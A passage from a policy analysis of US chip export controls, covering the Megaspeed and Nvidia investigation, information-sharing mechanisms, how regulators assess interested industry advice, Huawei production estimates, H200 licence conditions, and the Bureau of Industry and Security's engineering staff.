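| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs opened their own investigation | Singapore suspected false declarations about servers | Singapore |
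| May 2025 | BIS asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Nvidia learned that BIS was examining this customer | US departments and Teter |
| June 2025 | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Nvidia knew of the block; server makers may not have | US departments and Nvidia |
| 24 June 2025 | BIS inspected Megaspeed in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang | Megaspeed learned of the US inquiry, and so did Singapore | US departments and Singapore |
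| From July 2025 | Singapore asked for US help in getting information from the server maker Supermicro | US officials learned what Singapore's police were missing | Singapore |
| August 2025 | Teter contacted BIS investigators about the case | They declined to discuss it | A Commerce official and Teter |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request | Justice took over the criminal case | Unnamed officials; the departments confirm only that Justice took the lead |
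| October 2025 | Teter ordered a block on sales to Megaspeed | Jensen Huang learned of it "right away", according to Teter | Teter |
| 12 November 2026 | Singapore said it had received "limited information or assistance" about Supermicro | The public learned of the complaint | Singapore |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List | All sellers had formal notice | BIS |
| 1–2 December 2026 | House committees interviewed Jensen Huang and Teter | Congress heard conflicting accounts of the block | The committees |

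As of 7 December, prosecutors had not announced charges against Megaspeed in either country, and both investigations were continuing. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws. Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary BIS listed at the same time, says the subsidiary never diverted restricted chips. The US Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December about alleged delays in his department's chip investigations.

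Singapore concluded in February 2026 that it did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the server declarations. It gave her a stern warning for knowingly giving the police inaccurate information, and barred her from returning. It is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

### June or October

The US departments and Nvidia say Nvidia blocked Megaspeed in June 2025. But according to the House committee's summary, Teter ordered the block in October, and Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026), which reviewed the 183-page interview transcript, gives the same month. Sharpe Research also checked 32 claims that lawmakers had made about the interview. It found three that were not in the transcript and none that the transcript contradicted.

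Both dates could be right if Nvidia acted in stages, for example by stopping its own sales first and later blocking Megaspeed's subsidiaries. The committee's summary does not mention an earlier step. The departments did not explain how they knew the June date. If they got it from Nvidia, their statement does not independently confirm it.

The difference matters because of what happened in August. According to the committee's summary of Teter's account, he learned by email that Jensen Huang and other Nvidia executives had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss Singapore's investigation. He then spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer. Soon afterwards he raised the "strange issue" with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who directed him to the enforcement staff.

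If Nvidia had not yet blocked Megaspeed, Teter had an obvious reason to ask officials whether the customer was safe, but his questions are harder to explain as a check on future sales if Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June. Teter acknowledged that one "must consider the possibility" that Jensen Huang wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang.

The two men also disagree about when Huang learned of the block. Jensen Huang told the committees' leaders that he did not know "until later, quite a bit later", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026). Teter said he told Huang that Nvidia should do it, "and he accepted it". Huang testified that Teter was responsible for checking customers and dealing with the government, but Sharpe Research reports that both men eventually described export compliance as a shared job.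 Officials who want to warn a large company therefore need to know who there can stop a sale.

### Whether the government failed to warn Nvidia

Nvidia told the Financial Times that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List and had not been named in an "is informed" letter when Nvidia blocked it. If that is true, Nvidia gave up the sales before any formal notice required it to. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) points out that this makes Jensen Huang's position easier to defend and Lutnick's harder. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner.

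Members of both parties in Congress are pursuing the question. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has asked why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, wants a list of every "is informed" letter BIS has sent since the start of 2025. The list would show whether BIS had warned any server makers about Megaspeed. That matters because server makers sell most of Nvidia's chips.

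Nvidia did have informal notice. When BIS asks a seller about every direct and indirect sale to one customer, the seller can guess that the customer is under suspicion. If the late 2024 request also came from investigators, Nvidia had that hint months earlier.

The investigators also had a good reason not to answer Teter in August. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to provide information about an ongoing investigation. He had just spoken to the person they were investigating, and his chief executive was in touch with her. Anything they told Nvidia could have reached Megaspeed, even if nobody at Nvidia meant any harm.

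That explains why they kept the evidence to themselves, but not why BIS took so long to restrict sales. BIS could have sent Nvidia and the main server makers a letter requiring licences for Megaspeed without giving reasons. Before the June inspection, such a letter might have alerted Megaspeed. After the inspection, Megaspeed already knew that BIS was investigating, but BIS still took 17 months to list it. Prosecutors might have wanted sales to continue so they could follow the chips, but the departments didn't give this as a reason in their statement.

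Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, describes events in an order that could suggest the August contact caused the pause. According to Public Trust Tracker's summary of the New York Times account, BIS staff refused to meet Teter, Nvidia's lawyer, and forwarded his emails to Kessler, who told them within hours to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce paused its work later, at the Justice Department's request. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the decision, but the public evidence so far shows only that the company tried to talk to the investigators.

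Singapore has a stronger complaint about being left out. It says it did not know of US interest in Megaspeed until BIS inspected the company in June 2025. Singapore's police were already investigating Megaspeed by then, and a minister had spoken publicly in March about the wider server investigation. To find out whether servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia had then gone somewhere else, the police needed records from Supermicro, an American company. They say Supermicro gave limited cooperation.

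Singapore asked US authorities for help on 7 July 2025 and has repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI since September. The joint US statement does not mention these requests. The Justice Department may have been protecting its own cases, since US prosecutors have accused several Supermicro employees of smuggling in connection with another buyer. But if Singapore's police couldn't get the records, they would have found it harder to prove that a declaration was false, and the US would have lost a chance to see Megaspeed's suppliers charged abroad.

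### Whether Nvidia failed to look

Teter told the committees that neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership structure raised concerns when Nvidia reviewed it as a prospective customer, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026). This is the most damaging evidence about Nvidia's own checks. A company without revenue is close to BIS's published example of a customer with little or no business background, so Nvidia had reason to ask more questions even without secret information.

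New cloud companies often borrow to buy chips before they have tenants, and many international businesses have complicated ownership, so a reviewer who rejected every customer like this would turn away many honest ones. But the reviewer could have asked who was lending Megaspeed the money and who had agreed to rent its computers, and Megaspeed should have been able to answer both.

Nvidia's later checks produced a clearer warning. Megaspeed had reportedly imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites. The gap calls for an explanation from the customer, but it does not prove smuggling, because some of the chips could have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit. According to the House committee, Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated up to 50 missing Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. That may be reasonable for a site with 50,000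 chips, where a few dozen could be away for repair, but less so for a site with 200.

Teter indicated that Nvidia may also not have told its server makers that it had blocked Megaspeed. If Supermicro or another manufacturer did not know, Megaspeed could still have bought Nvidia chips inside a finished server. Adding Megaspeed to the Entity List in the summer of 2025 would have stopped every law-abiding supplier from selling it those servers, whether or not Nvidia had warned them.

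The case against Nvidia still depends partly on whether Megaspeed diverted any chips. Jensen Huang said in his prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, it had not. Meeks reported that by the end of the interview Huang accepted that some Nvidia chips had reached China, but those chips could have come from other buyers. Chinese companies could also have rented Megaspeed's computers remotely without moving any chips, and BIS generally did not restrict remote access until November 2026.

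The two criticisms are compatible. Even without help from Washington, Nvidia had enough information to question Megaspeed more closely before its first large sale to the company. Once BIS had inspected Megaspeed, only the government could warn every supplier at once, but it waited until the case had become a public scandal.

### What banks hear from the Treasury

American banks routinely help investigators without learning much about a case. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) sends more than 14,000 financial institutions a confidential list, usually every two weeks, of people and companies that investigators suspect of money laundering or terrorism. The institutions have two weeks to search their recent accounts and transactions. They report only whether they found a match, and they are not allowed to tell the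 customer.

BIS could do something similar for chips by sending Nvidia, AMD, the server makers and the main distributors a list of company names, delivery addresses and serial numbers, and asking which ones appear in their records. If four suppliers each reported selling 500 chips to the same small company, BIS would learn that the company had bought 2,000, without telling any supplier about the others' sales. Sending the list to all of them would also avoid the problem that arose with Nvidia, when a single company received a request and went looking for the reason.

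Other parts of the banking system would be harder to apply to chips. Banks have compliance departments and government examiners who check that they search their records properly. Many chip resellers have neither. Some are abroad, where US officials can't easily make them keep a secret, and a crooked reseller anywhere would warn its customer.

A bigger difficulty is deciding when to stop sales to a suspect. Investigators sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspicious account open so they can watch the money move, and courts may be able to freeze what is left. But if BIS lets a seller ship another 1,000 chips to a suspect, those chips may be in a Chinese data centre within weeks. BIS would therefore need to tell recipients of the list whether to continue, delay or refuse a sale, and promise not to penalise them for following the instruction. Otherwise a company that found a customer on the list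 would have to guess whether it now had "knowledge" that made the sale illegal.

Banks may also share information with each other about suspected money laundering. Section 314(b) of the same act protects them from lawsuits if they register with FinCEN and follow its rules. A similar protection would help a server maker ask a rival why it had dropped a customer.

Since 2022, FinCEN and BIS have jointly told banks how to recognise payments connected with evading export controls, and banks can mark their reports of such payments so that BIS can find them. A bank may see that an unknown company in Hong Kong is paying for a Malaysian firm's servers. The server maker might never learn this. BIS could use several such reports to write a warning for sellers, as long as it removed anything that identified the banks or their reports.

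### Protection for sharing cyber threats

Companies have also been reluctant to share evidence of computer attacks, for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected them from lawsuits over sharing certain technical details, such as the internet address an attacker used. It also exempted this sharing from antitrust law, exempted the information from public-records requests, and limited how regulators could use it against the companies. Companies had to remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

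Chip companies would benefit from the same kind of protection, particularly the antitrust exemption, since competitors worry that exchanging customer information could expose them to antitrust claims. Congress would have to define what they could share. A serial number, a warehouse address or a forged delivery document would help other sellers spot a smuggler, but those sellers don't need to know what an honest customer paid or how many chips it ordered.

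The act also required federal agencies to find ways of sharing classified information about threats, including by declassifying the useful part. An official might know from an intercepted call that a warehouse in Johor is sending servers to China. Sellers need only the address, so BIS could give it to them without mentioning the call. This works less well if only two people knew about the warehouse, because the smuggler could then work out who had talked.

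However, a company that reports a computer attack is normally the victim, whereas a chip seller that reports a customer may expose its own earlier sales. The cyber law protected information sharing but did not excuse a company's other offences, so a similar law for chips would not remove that risk.

A mistaken warning about a chip buyer also does more damage than a mistaken block on an internet address, which a company can usually lift the same day. If suppliers privately circulate the name of an honest cloud company, that company may be unable to buy chips and never find out why. A company on the Entity List at least knows it is listed and can ask BIS to remove it. Private warnings would need an expiry date, and an official would have to review the evidence before renewing them.

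Congress would also have to make the protection last. It let the cyber law lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and companies that shared information then could not be sure the law protected them. A distributor deciding whether to report its largest customer would want to know that the protection would still be in force if the customer sued.

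## Checking what companies say and keeping the regulator independent

Legal protection might persuade a distributor to tell officials about a customer, but officials would still have to decide whether to believe what it said. AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026) describes testimony by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, about a charge President Trump was considering on H200 sales to China. Teter said Jensen Huang told Trump that 25 per cent would make the sales unviable. The government chose 25 per cent, and Nvidia still negotiated for licences and shipped some chips. Huang may have meant what he said, since Nvidia sold few H200s in China. But he had a reason to say it whether or not it was true, so Trump could learn little from it.

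### When officials can believe interested advice

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much anyone can learn from such an adviser. In their model, an expert knows a fact and sends a message about it to a decision-maker. The expert gives up nothing by sending the message and can't prove that it is true. Both sides know that they prefer somewhat different decisions.

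Suppose the right limit for a chip rule lies anywhere from 0 (the strictest) to 1 (the loosest), with every value equally likely. Only the company knows the right value. The official wants to set that limit, the company wants it 0.05 higher, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the limit that is set and the one it prefers.

If the official believed exact figures, a company that knew the right limit was 0.40 would say 0.45. An official who expected this would subtract 0.05, so the company would add more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. But the company can still credibly say roughly where the limit should be:

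| The company says | Right limit is between | The official sets |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 and 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Middle" | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "High" | 0.47 and 1 | 0.73 |

If the right limit is 0.40, the company wants 0.45. Saying "middle" gets it a limit of 0.30, which is 0.15 lower than it wants, while saying "high" gets it 0.73, which is 0.28 higher. The company therefore does better by truthfully saying "middle".

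The breaks fall where the company doesn't care which of two messages it sends. Each range must therefore be 0.2 wider than the one below it, which is four times the company's bias. If the lowest range has width *x*, the three widths are *x*, *x* + 0.2 and *x* + 0.4. They add up to 1, so *x* is about 0.13. A fourth range would not fit, because the extra widths alone would come to 1.2. At a bias of 0.25, a second range would have to be 1.0 wider than the first, so even two ranges would not fit and the official learns nothing from the company's message.

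On a TPP scale from 0 to 10,000, a company that wanted the limit set 500 above the right level could credibly tell officials only whether the right level is below about 1,300, between about 1,300 and 4,700, or above about 4,700. The lowest range is the narrowest because a company that wants loose rules rarely gains by arguing for a strict limit. Officials can therefore give more weight to a statement that goes against the company's interest.

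Even these rough answers cut the official's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016. The official would do better still by letting the company choose the limit, which would then always be wrong by 0.05, a squared error of 0.0025. Wouter Dessein made this point in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). It supports letting industry set minor standards, where the two sides want nearly the same thing, but it is a poor argument for letting Nvidia choose a limit on sales to China, where they may want very different limits.

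The model also assumes that the official knows how biased the company is, that the two deal with each other only once and that lying has no penalty. Nvidia deals with BIS constantly, and knowingly making a false statement to the bureau can be a crime, so its engineers may be more candid than the model predicts. But officials rarely know how biased a company is. The exact breaks at 0.13 and 0.47 therefore don't carry over to a real rule, but officials should still ask for more evidence the more a company stands to gain from a precise figure.

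### Evidence and rival advisers

Companies can sometimes prove what they say. For example, a chip designer that opposes location checks might have tested how often they wrongly fail. The result could be 1, 5 or 10 per cent, and the designer would like officials to think it was high. If it was 10 per cent, the designer will show them the report. Officials will then assume that a designer that shows nothing found 5 per cent or less. A designer that found 5 per cent will therefore show its report too, so that officials don't think it found 1 per cent.

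Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described this effect in 1981. It depends on officials knowing that the company has a result and can't fake the report. A company may report nothing because it has no data or wants to protect a trade secret. Officials can make these reasons harder to use as excuses by asking in writing whether the company has run the test, and by letting it show the result to an independent engineer in confidence.

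When nobody can prove a claim, officials can ask a second expert. In the model from Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001), hearing both experts always helps if they lean in opposite directions, but if they lean the same way, it is no better than hearing the less biased one alone. Nvidia and AMD both want to sell more chips, so their agreement that a limit is too strict is weak evidence. Agreement between Nvidia and Anthropic, which supports tight controls, would be stronger evidence.

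A company with opposing interests can't check a claim if it lacks the relevant knowledge. Anthropic can say how well a chip trains a model, but it can't check Nvidia's production costs, and neither company has seen inside Huawei's factories.

### How many AI chips Huawei can make

Both sides of the argument over H200 sales depend on Huawei's output. Withholding Nvidia's chips would achieve little if Huawei could soon supply most of what Chinese developers want, but otherwise every H200 sold would add to the developers' supply. The Trump administration, led on this by its AI adviser David Sacks, agreed with Huang that sales would hold back Chinese rivals. BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* reports that Pottinger called that idea a "fantasy" at a congressional hearing.

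The main estimates mostly concern Huawei's Ascend line, and the 910C in particular:

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, June 2025 | 200,000 Ascend chips at most | None given | Showing that the controls worked |
| Huawei's plans, as Bloomberg reported them in September 2025 | About 300,000 910Cs | About 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies for the whole line | Winning Chinese customers, but also avoiding tighter controls |
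| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | About 800,000 Ascend chips | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs from Chinese-made memory alone | Selling research to investors and chip companies |
| White House officials, as Bloomberg reported in December 2025 | None given | "A few million" 910Cs | Justifying H200 sales |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | None given | Less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power | A reputation for accuracy; relies on other analysts for Huawei |

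Nvidia's warnings were less specific. Huang talked about how fast China's chip industry was growing, which supported his case for selling there. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in June 2025 that the United States had exaggerated his company's achievements, but he had reason to play them down because a company that looks weak attracts fewer restrictions.

The figures differ partly because they count different things. A 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 chips. Kessler was talking about what Huawei could produce that year, whereas SemiAnalysis included chips made with dies Huawei had already obtained from TSMC. Huawei got more than two million of these dies through shell companies, enough for about a million 910Cs. An official estimating how many chips Chinese developers would receive needed to include them, while one assessing how well China's factories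 worked needed to leave them out.

Memory may limit production more than dies do. Each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so Huawei's output can't exceed the smaller of two numbers:

910Cs ≤ working dies ÷ 2, and 910Cs ≤ memory stacks ÷ 8

SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about two million memory stacks in 2026. That would be enough for only 250,000 Huawei chips, even if Huawei had enough dies for 800,000. To make more, Huawei would have to use stockpiled or smuggled memory. An official could therefore learn more by asking Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron about memory than by asking Nvidia about Huawei.

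The government's estimates changed the most. The White House figure for 2026 was at least ten times Kessler's figure for 2025. Officials may have learned about the stockpiled dies between the two estimates, or expected new factories to open. But Kessler gave the low estimate while defending the controls to Congress, and the White House gave the high one while explaining why it would loosen them. Officials have interests too, so they should show how they reached their estimates, just as companies should.

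Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes, so outsiders can't say exactly who was right, but the White House figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's. A 910C has about four-fifths of an H100's TPP, so three million of them would equal about 2.4 million H100s. For that to be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, Nvidia would have to make the equivalent of more than 60 million H100s in 2026. That is about nine times all the Blackwell chips it had shipped outside China by October 2025. Kessler's figure was probably too low as a count of the chips that reached Chinese developers, because of the dies from TSMC.

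H200 sales didn't settle whether American chips would slow Huawei. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that "very few" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By November, H200s were piling up in Hong Kong while Beijing held back its own approvals, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

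### The draft conditions for H200 sales

Early in 2026, Kessler sent Teter the security conditions that the government proposed to attach to H200 licences. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Republican majority's summary of Teter's sworn testimony, he then shared them with the Chinese companies that wanted the chips, to assist Kessler. The companies included Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps Tencent and Baidu. Teter combined their proposed edits into a single position and, at Kessler's request, joined a call with several US agencies to present it.

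The full transcript, released on 7 December 2026, gives more detail on the exchange. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026) provides page references. Teter said that Kessler wanted one set of terms for the licences, according to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026). AsiaOne reports that Teter had asked the buyers whether they could comply, and that he relayed their concerns and edits.

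The buyers also asked to add two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, as manufacturers for the H200 sales. The committee's majority describes them as reported Chinese front companies. When lawmakers raised reports that they might be fronts for smuggling, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. It matters under the January 2026 policy because that policy rules out military use, and without controls on diversion, a military laboratory that couldn't get a licence could obtain the chips from a Chinese company that had one.

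Representative Ro Khanna asked about a reported Nvidia proposal to apply some customer checks only to purchases of $1 billion or more. Teter couldn't remember the final threshold. He said cloud companies might reject the terms if they had to check smaller users in more detail. Under a $1 billion threshold, a buyer paying $30,000 per chip could have acquired more than 33,000 H200s without those checks. Their combined TPP would be about 44 times the level at which the November 2026 rule restricts remote access.

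The majority said in its headline that "Chinese military companies" helped write the conditions. Teter's testimony supports the claim that the buyers proposed changes, but it is unclear how many the agencies accepted.

In February, Nvidia described itself as an intermediary between the government and the customers who would have to follow the restrictions. "We aren't able to accept or reject license conditions on our own," a spokesperson said in The Standard's *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*. The company also said that the conditions had to be commercially practical or the market would move to foreign alternatives.

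Kessler defended the January policy in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, saying that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a hearing on 10 February that his department had worked out the terms with the State Department and that Nvidia "must live with" them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026). In these statements, neither official explained why Nvidia's lawyer presented the buyers' views to the agencies.

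### What BIS gained and risked by asking the buyers

Asking an applicant about draft conditions is normal. A former Commerce official told Reuters that the department usually circulates a licence with its proposed conditions to State, Defense and Energy. Once they agree, Commerce may ask the applicant whether it can accept the terms. Any changes the applicant suggests go back to the other departments for agreement.

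The buyers knew things that Nvidia and the government did not. The January policy requires information on remote users tied to countries such as Iran, Cuba and Venezuela. Only a cloud company such as Alibaba can say whether its systems record this information and whether Chinese law would let it hand it over. A licence with a condition that no buyer can meet is in effect a refusal, and if the government wants to refuse, it should do so openly.

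However, the buyers also learned from the draft which checks to expect. BIS could have withheld the text and just asked whether they recorded the identity and location of each remote user. It had even more reason to hide how it planned to catch violations, since buyers don't need to know that to say whether they can comply.

Nvidia was also a poor choice to combine the answers. Nvidia and its buyers all wanted terms that would let the sales go ahead, so nobody who handled the edits had a commercial reason to point out a loophole. The agencies would have learned more from each company's original edits. Where Alibaba objected to a check that ByteDance accepted, for example, officials could have asked what Alibaba found difficult.

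Letting the buyers suggest intermediaries was even riskier. An official can reasonably ask which manufacturers a buyer already uses, but investigators should check those companies before anyone negotiates over them.

Agreeing to a condition also achieves little unless someone checks that the buyer keeps to it. Teter said he was not aware of Nvidia carrying out any checks on H200s inside China after shipment. He couldn't recall whether the licences required follow-up inspections, and he had not initiated any, Evans reports. Nvidia's tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, has more than 100,000 chips enrolled, but Teter said it was not well suited to the H200, which is from an older generation.

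### How a regulator can come to serve an industry

Critics of the episode worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often get the regulation they want because each company has a lot at stake, while any loss to the public is spread over millions of people, who have little reason to organise. Export controls make this imbalance worse because the public may never learn which chip helped design a weapon, whereas Nvidia knows immediately what a refused licence costs it.

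Industry can capture a regulator without bribing anyone. An agency that can't work out a chip's performance itself has to ask the company that designed it, and officials who speak to the same helpful engineers every week may start to see problems as those engineers do.

A looser rule isn't proof of capture, though. An elected president can decide that more trade is worth more risk, and Trump announced the H200 decision himself. How officials carried it out is more revealing. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. According to Stanciuc, two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. These accounts are anonymous, but the licence records should show whether other departments objected and how BIS responded.

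The government's auditors found an older weakness in the same process. In GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), officials from the reviewing departments said that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS said those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. It may have been right, but the departments couldn't check before the licence was issued.

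The government can also acquire its own financial interest in chip sales. *Bessent vs Lutnick* (2026) reports that Trump allowed H200 sales on the condition that 25 per cent of the revenue would go to the US government. BIS doesn't keep the money, but its leaders answer to a president who asked for it. To keep the security review independent, the officials who carry it out should have no part in setting or collecting the charge.

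### Records and conflict-of-interest rules

A log of contacts would make it easier to judge episodes like this one. Other US agencies already keep such logs. Anyone who privately lobbies the Federal Communications Commission about a pending rule must usually file a public summary within two business days. The White House office that reviews regulations publishes a list of its meetings with outsiders.

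For each meeting about a chip rule, BIS could record who attended, which text they saw, what change they asked for and what officials did about it. BIS could publish the record immediately if the rule would loosen controls. If the rule would tighten them, BIS could give the record to the reviewing departments at once but publish it only once the rule took effect, so that buyers didn't learn of the rule early. Trade secrets could stay in a confidential annex.

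Phone calls should count too. When chip companies complain about delays, Kessler tells them to call him to get a licence approved, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, which cites people familiar with the matter. That favours companies whose executives can reach him, and a call leaves no record unless someone makes one.

Federal law already restricts conflicts of interest. Officials generally can't work on matters that affect their own finances, for example because they own more than a small amount of stock in an affected company. Senior officials must wait a year after leaving before they lobby their old agency. Former officials are also banned for life from switching sides in a particular case, but this ban generally covers licences and investigations, not general rules. An official could therefore write a technical limit, leave BIS and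 later advise a chip designer on how to stay below it. BIS could ask those who write limits to accept a longer waiting period, though this would make the jobs harder to fill.

Fear of this "revolving door" can be excessive. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, studied lawyers at the US financial markets regulator. Those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps because toughness showed off their skills. The results were less reassuring for lawyers based in Washington. The finding also may not apply to officials who write chip rules, because a future employer may be more impressed by an understanding of the industry's problems than by toughness.

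Companies should name the person responsible for what they tell officials. Export compliance at Nvidia was a shared job, and Representative Gregory Meeks concluded that the company "had no real person in charge", according to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). A single executive who had to sign each important technical statement would have a reason to check whether it was true.

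### Rival questions and independent tests

Officials can learn more from rival companies by asking them all the same measurable question. For example, BIS could ask Nvidia, AMD, Anthropic and a cloud company how long 2,000 chips of a given design would take to train a specified model. Each would answer without seeing the others' replies. If Nvidia said 60 days and Anthropic said 30, officials would know what to test. They should also ask each company what assumptions it made, because the gap could come from differences in software rather than an attempt to mislead.

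The January 2026 policy already requires independent laboratories in the United States to test H200-class chips before they go to China. Reuters reported that many people see the requirement partly as a way to bring the chips into the country so that the government can collect its 25 per cent. The tests can still confirm a chip's performance, but not who will use it.

Test results can also depend on who chooses and pays the tester. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors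 were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

BIS could do the same by charging applicants a testing fee, choosing the laboratory itself and having a few chips retested elsewhere. A chip laboratory may have more reputation to lose than a local pollution auditor, but it may also depend on a few large customers and be tempted to please them.

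### Whether BIS has enough experts

BIS needs engineers of its own to choose the tests and understand the results. From fiscal 2013 to fiscal 2024, its funding roughly doubled and its funded posts rose from 403 to 585, GAO found. But the unit that writes rules and reviews licences hardly grew:

| Part of BIS | Funded posts, 2013 | Funded posts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Export Administration (rules and licences) | 217 | 218 |
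| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 |
| Technology supply-chain office, created in 2022 | 0 | 104 |
| Whole bureau, including management | 403 | 585 |

The supply-chain office deals with foreign technology coming into the United States, so more than half of the new posts had little to do with exports. BIS last made a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016, six years before the first broad chip controls. GAO recommended a new long-term plan, and the Commerce Department agreed.

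By spring 2026, the bureau's headcount had fallen by 101, or 19 per cent, since 2024. Nearly a fifth of Export Administration's staff had left, and ten of that unit's 12 most senior posts had changed hands. Across the bureau, at least 15 licensing officers had left. The departures included several engineers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences, according to Transport Topics.

Licensing also slowed. According to figures the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from its members, licences for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, twice the bureau's overall average of 38 days in fiscal 2023. The averages cover different kinds of exports, so the comparison is rough, and the association wants faster approvals.

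The number of licences the bureau processed fell by about 25 per cent in 2025. A person familiar with the bureau's operations attributed some of the decline to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 per cent fall in applications. But the bureau also processed roughly 12 per cent fewer licences for each application it received. That might be due to the shutdown or to Kessler's insistence on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, though the same person denied that tighter control had caused a backlog.

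BIS is getting more money, but not necessarily for engineers. Its budget rose 23 per cent for fiscal 2026, with most of the increase going to enforcement staff. Legis1 reports that in July 2026 Kessler defended a request for a further $215 million at a hearing where he called the enforcement unit overburdened. If an engineer cost $240,000 a year, the Congressional Budget Office's average for staff under the Chip Security Act, a team of 20 would cost $4.8 million, or about 2 per cent of the requested increase.

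### Where BIS could find engineers

BIS could hire engineers permanently, borrow them from industry or research centres, use the Energy Department's national laboratories, or pay outside analysts.

| Option | Main advantage | Main risk | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent hiring | They remember why earlier limits failed | Low pay and slow recruitment | Writing limits and questioning companies |
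| Secondment from industry | Up-to-date knowledge of products and factories | Loyalty to the employer | Narrow questions about production |
| National laboratories | Large computers and staff with security clearances | Other priorities; reliance on chip suppliers | Testing chips and redesign scenarios |
| Contracted analysts | Speed and market data | Clients who profit from the findings | Estimating output and smuggling |

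Permanent engineers would be the most useful, because someone has to compare one year's claims with the next year's products. An engineer who had followed the H800 would have quickly checked the H20 for features that the 2023 limits did not cover. Chip companies can pay far more than the civil service, so BIS would have to recruit people who want public work or are leaving industry. It could at least promise them a say in the rules. People familiar with the matter said that staff warned Kessler that the rule on affiliates of listed companies would be hard to implement, and that he went ahead anyway. A person familiar with the bureau's operations disputes that account.

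Secondment is faster but limits what the person can do. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and non-profit research centres, but not from companies, for an initial period of up to two years. A company engineer can join as a temporary government employee for up to 130 days a year. If the engineer keeps their company job, conflict-of-interest law generally prevents them from working on matters that affect the employer, unless the agency grants a waiver. An Nvidia engineer could explain to BIS how factories disable parts of a die, but shouldn't see AMD's licence application or the next threshold.

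National laboratories such as Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore run some of the world's largest supercomputers. Their staff know how linking many chips affects performance, and some hold the clearances needed to read intelligence reports. BIS could give a laboratory three months to try to get around a draft limit by designing the most useful chip it would still allow. The laboratory could tell officials which feature it had changed and how much AI performance it had kept. But laboratories buy their machines from Nvidia and AMD and work closely with both, so the staff who run such a test shouldn't also be negotiating the next purchase.

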